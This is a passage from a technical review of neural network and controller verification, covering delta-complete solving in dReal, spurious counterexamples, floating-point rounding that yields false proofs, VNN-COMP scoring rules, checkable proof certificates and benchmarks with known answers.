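They argue that spurious points do no harm, because they are only extra training samples and a final unsat answer is still a proof. This is right about correctness, but the loop of training and checking may never end. Their penalty is zero wherever the conditions hold, so a spurious point gives the training nothing to correct and dReal can report it again. They reduce this risk by making δ much smaller than the constant that sets the size of the excluded ball.

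Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Hyperlyve*, writing that false counterexamples corrupt the training set, but they do not measure the effect. The effect probably depends on the loss function. Their loss puts a small penalty even on states that barely satisfy the conditions, so a spurious counterexample would push the network towards a larger margin at that point.

*Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) puts a similar loop inside the solver. The method handles formulas with "for all" as well as "there exists", so it can search directly for a controller that works in every state.

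### Running time and the size of the excluded ball

*Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) describes δ as a setting that trades computing time for accuracy. A little more accuracy can take far more time, because with six variables, making the grid in the decidability proof ten times finer gives it a million times as many points. Pruning avoids most of this work where there is a clear margin, but near a target state the margin disappears and the solver has to keep splitting.

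Large networks also slow dReal down. It timed out on the cruise-control network ACC_Large, and *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties* (2023) could use it only on a simplified problem because the network had too many parameters. In a path-following test with a three-layer certificate, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that dReal took about 40 seconds and a new method took 0.03 seconds on an ordinary processor, at the same precision.

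FOSSIL, described in *Fossil 2.0* (2023), is a widely used tool for synthesizing certificates. An earlier paper in the same line of work, *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020), used exact arithmetic for polynomials and noted that δ-complete solving can produce spurious counterexamples. Yarbrough and colleagues ran FOSSIL and LyZNet with dReal and compared them with their own tool, Hyperlyve. The times below are in seconds, with a one-hour limit.

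| System | State variables | FOSSIL | LyZNet | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a network controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 11 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | timeout | 251 | 43 |
| Robot arm with a network controller | 4 | timeout | timeout | 3,194 |
| Epidemic model | 3 | 2.6 | 150 | 7 |
| Epidemic model | 5 | 112 | – | 10 |
| Epidemic model | 8 | timeout | – | 30 |

These times include training as well as checking, and the tools trained different kinds of networks, so dReal may not explain the whole gap. Hyperlyve trains a ReLU certificate, divides the states into regions where the certificate is affine, and checks each region separately against the original dynamics.

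It also excludes a much smaller neighbourhood of the target. Yarbrough and colleagues give its size as $10^{-6}$, compared with about $10^{-4}$ for FOSSIL and $10^{-2}$ for LyZNet. The shape of the certificate may help. For $\dot{x} = -x$, the piecewise affine certificate $V = |x|$ decreases at the rate $|x|$, so loosening by δ causes false alarms only within δ of the target, instead of $\sqrt{\delta}$.

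The radius of the ball that FOSSIL excludes depends on the experiment. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that FOSSIL's released settings use δ = $10^{-5}$ and that its Lyapunov example excludes a ball of radius 0.01. For three other FOSSIL benchmarks, it lists a radius of 0.1 in a domain of radius 1. The newer *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) still excludes a ball around the equilibrium to avoid numerical problems.

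Cao and colleagues rechecked FOSSIL's certificates without the exclusions and tolerances. FOSSIL had certified 8 of 49 systems under its own conditions. Five of these certificates passed the strict check. The solver returned δ-sat for the other three, so they are neither proved nor refuted.

Some mathematics can remove the need for an excluded ball. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) proves the condition near the target with an analytic bound and uses dReal for the shell outside it. A one-variable example shows the idea. For $\dot{x} = -x + x^3$ and $V = x^2$, the rate of change is

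$$-2x^2 + 2x^4 = x^2\,(-2 + 2x^2)$$

The whole expression equals 0 at $x = 0$, but the factor in brackets is at most −1.5 for $x$ between −½ and ½. Checking that factor instead gives the solver a large margin, and the proof covers every nonzero state in the range.

### dLinear and linear constraints

Linear queries can be decided without loosening the constraints, so the only benefit of δ is to save time. In *Delta-complete linear programming techniques for satisfiability and numerical optimisation* (2024), Sidaway describes dLinear4, a version of dReal modified for linear constraints. It runs the simplex method in floating-point arithmetic and checks the result with exact fractions. If the check fails, it repeats the calculation at higher precision, and Sidaway proves that this process always ends. A positive δ lets it stop early if a candidate solution violates the constraints by at most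 δ.

The user can also set δ to zero, which makes the answers exact. For property A, $y \le 1$, the input $x = 1$ gives $y = 1$ and so satisfies the loosened violation condition for every positive δ, but with δ = 0 the only possible answer is unsat.

Most of the speed seems to come from floating-point simplex rather than from loosening the constraints. On most problems derived from linear programming, dLinear4 outperformed Z3 and CVC4 even with δ = 0, and a positive δ saved some more time on larger problems. This suggests that users of linear solvers can avoid much of the slowdown from exact arithmetic without accepting spurious counterexamples.

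dLinear's use on neural networks is at an earlier stage. *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of slides about the tool, compares it with α-β-CROWN, nnenum, Marabou and one other verifier. dLinear is the only one of the five marked as supporting all the listed kinds of constraint, including "or" and unbounded inputs, and the only one not marked as efficient. Its bound propagation was still basic: it used only explicit bounds and equations, without carrying ranges through the whole network.

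### Is a δ-sat answer a useful warning?

Gao and colleagues defend δ-sat answers by arguing that a system can hardly count as safe if a tiny change would make it unsafe. This is convincing when the loosening corresponds to something physical. For example, a car that always leaves exactly enough room to brake could crash because of a small sensor error, and its designers should want to know about that risk.

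But δ changes the formula, and a small change to the formula can matter even when the system itself tolerates disturbances. The system $\dot{x} = -x$ returns to its target after any disturbance, yet a solver checking the certificate $x^2$ can return δ-sat for every δ. The physical effect of δ also depends on how the engineer writes the constraint. For example, the cruise-control conditions $p \ge v^2/200$ and $200p \ge v^2$ are equivalent, but if the gap $p$ is in metres, a δ of 0.001 loosens the first by a millimetre and the second by five thousandths of a millimetre.

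An unsat answer also does not show that a property is robust, because the solver may return unsat in the grey area. An engineer who needs a margin should write it into the specification and prove the stricter property.

Gao and colleagues accept that the robustness argument does not apply to theorem proving, where the only question is whether a statement is true. They suggest trying again with a smaller δ after each δ-sat answer. This works if the statement holds with some margin, but for property B the retries could go on forever.

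It is safer to treat δ-sat as a form of unknown and check the point that comes with it. Cao and colleagues' tool does this. It uses a language model to propose certificates as formulas, then splits the proof into separate conditions. If the SMT solvers cannot settle a condition, a language model tries to prove it in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step.

In one example, a condition containing a cosine had to hold over the whole plane. Z3 and Yices do not support cosines, dReal requires bounded variables, and cvc5 timed out after 30 seconds. The third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded.

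The tool verified 81 certificates, which involved 296 conditions. With δ = 0.001, the solver returned δ-sat for eight of these conditions, and Lean proofs later showed that all eight were true. A tool that rejected a certificate on every δ-sat answer would therefore have rejected valid ones. These figures don't give a general false-alarm rate, because the sample contains only certificates that turned out to be valid.

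## Rounding errors and the checking of counterexamples

A dReal user chooses how far to loosen the constraints, and a δ-sat answer means that the loosened constraints can be satisfied. Rounding errors also shift constraints by small amounts, but the user does not control their size or direction, so the errors can produce false proofs as well as false counterexamples.

### One network, several outputs

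Storing a trained weight as a floating-point number rounds it, and every addition and multiplication rounds its result when the network runs. A verifier adds its own rounding errors unless it computes with exact fractions.

Suppose the small network uses input weights of 0.1 and −0.1 instead of 1 and −1, and multiplies each hidden unit by 10 at the output. On paper it still computes $|x|$, so property A, $y \le 1$, is true. But the 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is slightly too large, and the output at $x = 1$ depends on how the arithmetic is done:

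| Calculation | Output at $x = 1$ | Property A |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of exactly 0.1, exact arithmetic | 1 | true |
| Stored weight, exact arithmetic | 1.000000015 | false |
| Stored weight, 32-bit arithmetic, multiplying by 10 | 1 | true |
| Stored weight, 32-bit arithmetic, adding ten copies one by one | 1.00000012 | false |

An exact solver that reads the stored weights uses the second row. It returns sat with $x = 1$, which is correct for the formula but is a false counterexample for a program that multiplies by 10, because that program never outputs more than 1. If the engineer raises the limit to 1.00000005, the solver returns unsat. This is a false proof for a program that adds ten copies, because its output still exceeds the limit.

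Errors this small matter only where a property holds or fails by a very small margin. Weights of very different sizes can cause much larger errors, because a small number can be lost to rounding when the program adds it to a huge one.

In 2021, researchers showed that rounding errors can make a complete verifier return false proofs. Zombori and colleagues showed this with networks they designed to have weights of very different sizes. Jia and Rinard used trained image classifiers and found misclassified images in regions that the verifier had declared safe.

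Solver tolerances are another source of error. Floating-point solvers for linear and mixed-integer problems accept solutions that violate a constraint, often by up to a millionth. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot gave Gurobi a system of six trigonometric equations and compared its solution with those of IBEX, a solver that returns small boxes guaranteed to contain a solution. Three of Gurobi's six values were outside the nearest box, but only by about $10^{-14}$, an error that would rarely change a verdict.

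### False proofs from current verifiers

Tsao and Talbot also ran an experiment on networks and got more worrying results. They used SAT ReLU, a VNN-COMP benchmark that turns logical formulas into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their NP-completeness proof. The query requires $y_1 \ge 1$, which means the formula is true, and $y_2 \le 0$, which means every input is exactly 0 or 1.

The second output is never negative, so the condition $y_2 \le 0$ holds only when $y_2$ is exactly 0. If rounding raises a verifier's lower bound on $y_2$ from 0 to a billionth, the verifier will wrongly rule out every solution.

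Tsao and Talbot picked nine of the benchmark's 100 queries and allowed five minutes for each. They also switched off the attacks that many verifiers use to look for counterexamples before attempting a proof.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| PyRAT on a CPU | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT on a GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
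| α-β-CROWN on a CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α-β-CROWN on a GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |

All the wrong answers were false proofs. α-β-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark at VNN-COMP 2025, where it used attacks and a mixed-integer solver. If an attack finds a counterexample first, the verifier never runs the calculation that would have gone wrong, so a verifier with this kind of fault can still get good competition results.

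The test is small, and Tsao and Talbot did not trace the wrong answers to particular rounding errors. Rounding may have caused them, since the CPU version of PyRAT controls the direction of rounding, which the GPU version cannot do. But the CPU version timed out on both queries that the GPU version got wrong, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value always stays between them. It repeatedly halves the input box and runs the network on the midpoint of each piece. If a piece shrinks to a width of a millionth without a decision, JET returns unknown, where dReal would return δ-sat. JET made no mistakes, but it timed out on seven of the nine queries.

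### Verifying the program that runs

Careful rounding inside the verifier gives reliable bounds on the real-number network, but the deployed program does its own rounding, and its output can fall outside those bounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity made this argument in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). They built networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and these misled every verifier they tested.

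Even a single activation function can lose a property when it runs in floating point. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a cheap substitute for the sigmoid:

$$\mathrm{SoftSign}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + |x|}$$

In exact arithmetic, a larger input always gives a larger output. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second input gives a result halfway between two representable numbers, which rounds up and makes the denominator too large. A proof about the real-number function would not account for this rounding.

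One solution is to verify the program's source code with tools that were built for ordinary software and model every rounding step. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to whole networks. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest. The five tools below include every tool that gave an incorrect answer.

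| Tool | Correct | False counterexamples | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |

Many of the false counterexamples involved programs that call library functions such as the exponential. When Manino and colleagues supplied source code for these functions, CBMC and Pinaka avoided nearly all of these errors. A tool that lacks a function's definition probably has to let the function return almost any value. This relaxation produces spurious counterexamples in the same way as the relaxations of curves.

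These tools do not yet scale to realistic networks. Manino and colleagues included 296 programs based on small reinforcement-learning controllers. CBMC solved 80 of them, and the other tools solved none. No tool solved any of the 35 programs based on networks that estimate probability densities.

### Checking a counterexample by replay

A user can check a reported counterexample by replay, which means running its input through the real network and testing the result against the original specification, including any nonlinear atoms that the verifier dropped or approximated. This takes one run of the network, however long the verifier searched.

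Manino and colleagues translated the networks into C and replayed VNN-COMP counterexamples for 208 queries. The violation recurred for 206 of them, but none of the 11 counterexamples available for the other two reproduced it. Rounding therefore seems to invalidate few counterexamples on networks like these, even when the replay uses a different program.

The checker also needs a rule for counterexamples that narrowly violate the constraints. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated them by up to a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this was a mistake because loosening the constraints can turn a query with no solution into one that has solutions.

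Property B, $y \ge x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, shows the problem. Suppose the tolerance lets inputs exceed their limits by 0.0001, so $x = 1.00005$ is allowed. The network outputs 1.00005, but $x^2$ is about 1.00010, so the output is too small. A verifier could report this point and have it accepted, even though the property is true on the range the user specified. If a second verifier correctly proved the property, the organisers would count two contradictory answers as correct.

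According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the organisers already ignored the outputs in the counterexample files that year. They computed the outputs themselves with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. For 2026 they fixed the software versions (ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, running on a CPU) and adopted stricter rules:

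- The input must satisfy the original input constraints exactly, with no tolerance.
- If the computed output also satisfies the violation condition exactly, the counterexample is correct. It earns 10 points and shows that any verifier that returned unsat was wrong.
- If the output misses the violation condition by at most 0.0001, the counterexample is "correct with tolerance". It earns the full 10 points but cannot overturn another verifier's proof.
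- Any other counterexample is incorrect and costs 150 points.

Under these rules, $x = 1.00005$ is no longer a counterexample to property B. However, $x = 0$ would still earn full points, because the output there is 0, which is not less than $x^2$ but misses the condition by less than 0.0001. A verifier that proved the property would also earn 10 points. Contradictory answers can therefore still both score, as they did on the nonlinear cruise-control benchmark, but the verifier with the correct proof no longer loses 150 points because of a near miss.

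The replay also uses floating-point arithmetic, so, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, a point very close to the boundary may pass in one version of ONNX Runtime and fail in another. Fixing the version makes the verdict repeatable, but it still depends on that program. In the modified small network, for example, $x = 1$ violates property A if the program adds ten copies and satisfies it if the program multiplies by 10.

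### What the error counts include

Under this scoring, one mistake cancels 15 correct answers. Ladner and colleagues report that five of the 13 verifiers in the regular track had no incorrect results or missing counterexamples.

| Verifier | Errors | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
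| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP |
| SuperSimple | 14 | all on SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on dist_shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | both on cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α-β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The counts combine false proofs, counterexamples that failed the replay and counterexamples missing from the output. They also don't separate rounding errors from ordinary programming mistakes.

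Agate's total is probably a poor measure of its search. David Shriver, who wrote Agate, attributes the poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples before output. The safeNLP results support this explanation. On this set of 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers, the two leading verifiers each found counterexamples for 662 queries, and Agate received 661 penalties. Agate had probably identified nearly all the unsafe cases and then output the wrong points.

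NeuralSAT's errors are harder to interpret. The leading verifiers proved 418 of the safeNLP queries safe, and NeuralSAT correctly proved 390 of them. So at most 28 of its 86 errors were on safe queries, and at least 58 were on queries with counterexamples. In those cases NeuralSAT may have returned a false proof or reported an invalid point, and the published counts do not show which. Without the penalties, NeuralSAT would have placed third overall.

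The counts can also miss errors. The organisers detect a false proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample to the same query. Otherwise, the false proof earns 10 points. False proofs are more likely to go undetected in some benchmarks because their designers removed most of the unsafe queries in advance. The vision transformer benchmark's designers warn that, for this reason, it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

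### Proofs that another program can check

Replay cannot test an unsat answer, because there is no input to run. Instead, the verifier can export a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check.

For linear constraints, the certificate is the list of weights from Farkas' lemma. Suppose a verifier wants to prove that the original small network's output is always below 1.001, so the violation condition is $y \ge 1.001$. When the first ReLU is active and the second inactive, the relevant constraints are

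$$x \le 1, \quad h_1 - x \le 0, \quad h_2 \le 0, \quad y - h_1 - h_2 \le 0, \quad -y \le -1.001$$

With a weight of 1 on each, the variables cancel and the sum is $0 \le -0.001$, which is impossible. Anyone can check this addition without knowing how the verifier found the weights.

*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes a checker that runs three tests in exact rational arithmetic. No weight in the certificate may be negative, the variables must cancel, and the total on the right-hand side must be below zero. The verifier can find the weights in floating-point arithmetic, because an error in them can only make the checker reject the certificate.

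This format treats every inequality as "less than or equal to", so it cannot certify property A itself. The violation condition would become $y \ge 1$, which the network satisfies at $x = 1$. The total on the right would then be 0. A checker for properties with no slack has to track which inequalities are strict.

The certificates in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* tolerate small errors in the weights used to combine the constraints. The variables do not have to cancel completely, because the checker uses their upper and lower limits to calculate the largest value the remaining terms could reach. If the constraints require the sum to be zero but its largest possible value is negative, they contradict each other. Slightly inaccurate weights still give an exact proof if that value is far enough below zero.

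A proof for a whole network is a tree. Each branching point splits a ReLU into its two states, and the checker confirms that the split covers both. Each leaf has its own list of weights. The tree also contains lemmas about bounds, such as that if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is at most 5. These lemmas need separate proofs because they depend on the shape of the ReLU, which linear constraints alone do not capture.

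These proofs can become extremely large, partly because verifiers record many lemmas that they never use. *Proof Minimization* describes a method that starts from the contradiction at each leaf, traces which lemmas the contradiction depends on and deletes the others. The best version made proofs 37–82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30–88%. It added 7–20% to the verifier's running time.

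Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for unsat answers as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP. Such proofs would expose rounding errors and bugs in the verifier's search. They would not cover rounding in the deployed program, because a proof shows only that the formula has no solution.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Developers can also test a verifier on queries whose answers they already know. Manino and colleagues determined some of the answers for their C programs by running functions of one variable on every possible 32-bit input. This takes about four billion runs per function and is impractical with even two inputs.

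For larger networks, the designers construct each query so that they know its answer in advance. Manino and colleagues created their own SAT ReLU problems this way. To make a formula with a solution, they choose the solution first and add only clauses that it satisfies. To make one without a solution, they start with a contradiction, "$q$ and not $q$". They then repeatedly pick a clause $C$ and a new variable $z$, and replace $C$ with two clauses, "$C$ or $z$" and "$C$ or not $z$". The new clauses are together equivalent to $C$, so the formula gets longer but still has no solution.

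SoundnessBench contains counterexamples deliberately made hard to find with standard gradient-based attacks. It tests whether a verifier returns unsat merely because it found no counterexample. Five verifiers each proved 14 of the benchmark's 60 queries in 2026, which suggests that the other 46 have counterexamples. α-β-CROWN found 45 of these and got the remaining one wrong. NeuralSAT found 13 and made eight errors. SuperSimple, which uses gradient-based search, found none.

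Testing a verifier on programs with known answers can expose ordinary bugs as well as rounding errors. Manino and colleagues ran old versions of ESBMC on their programs and found a sharp rise in wrong answers in the 2022 and 2023 versions. The cause was a faulty implementation of the k-induction proof technique, not floating-point arithmetic. The developers, who include Manino and colleagues, discovered the bug only after an earlier version of the benchmark was released. The number of wrong answers then fell from 295 to zero in the 2024 version, rose to ten in 2025 and returned to zero in 2026.
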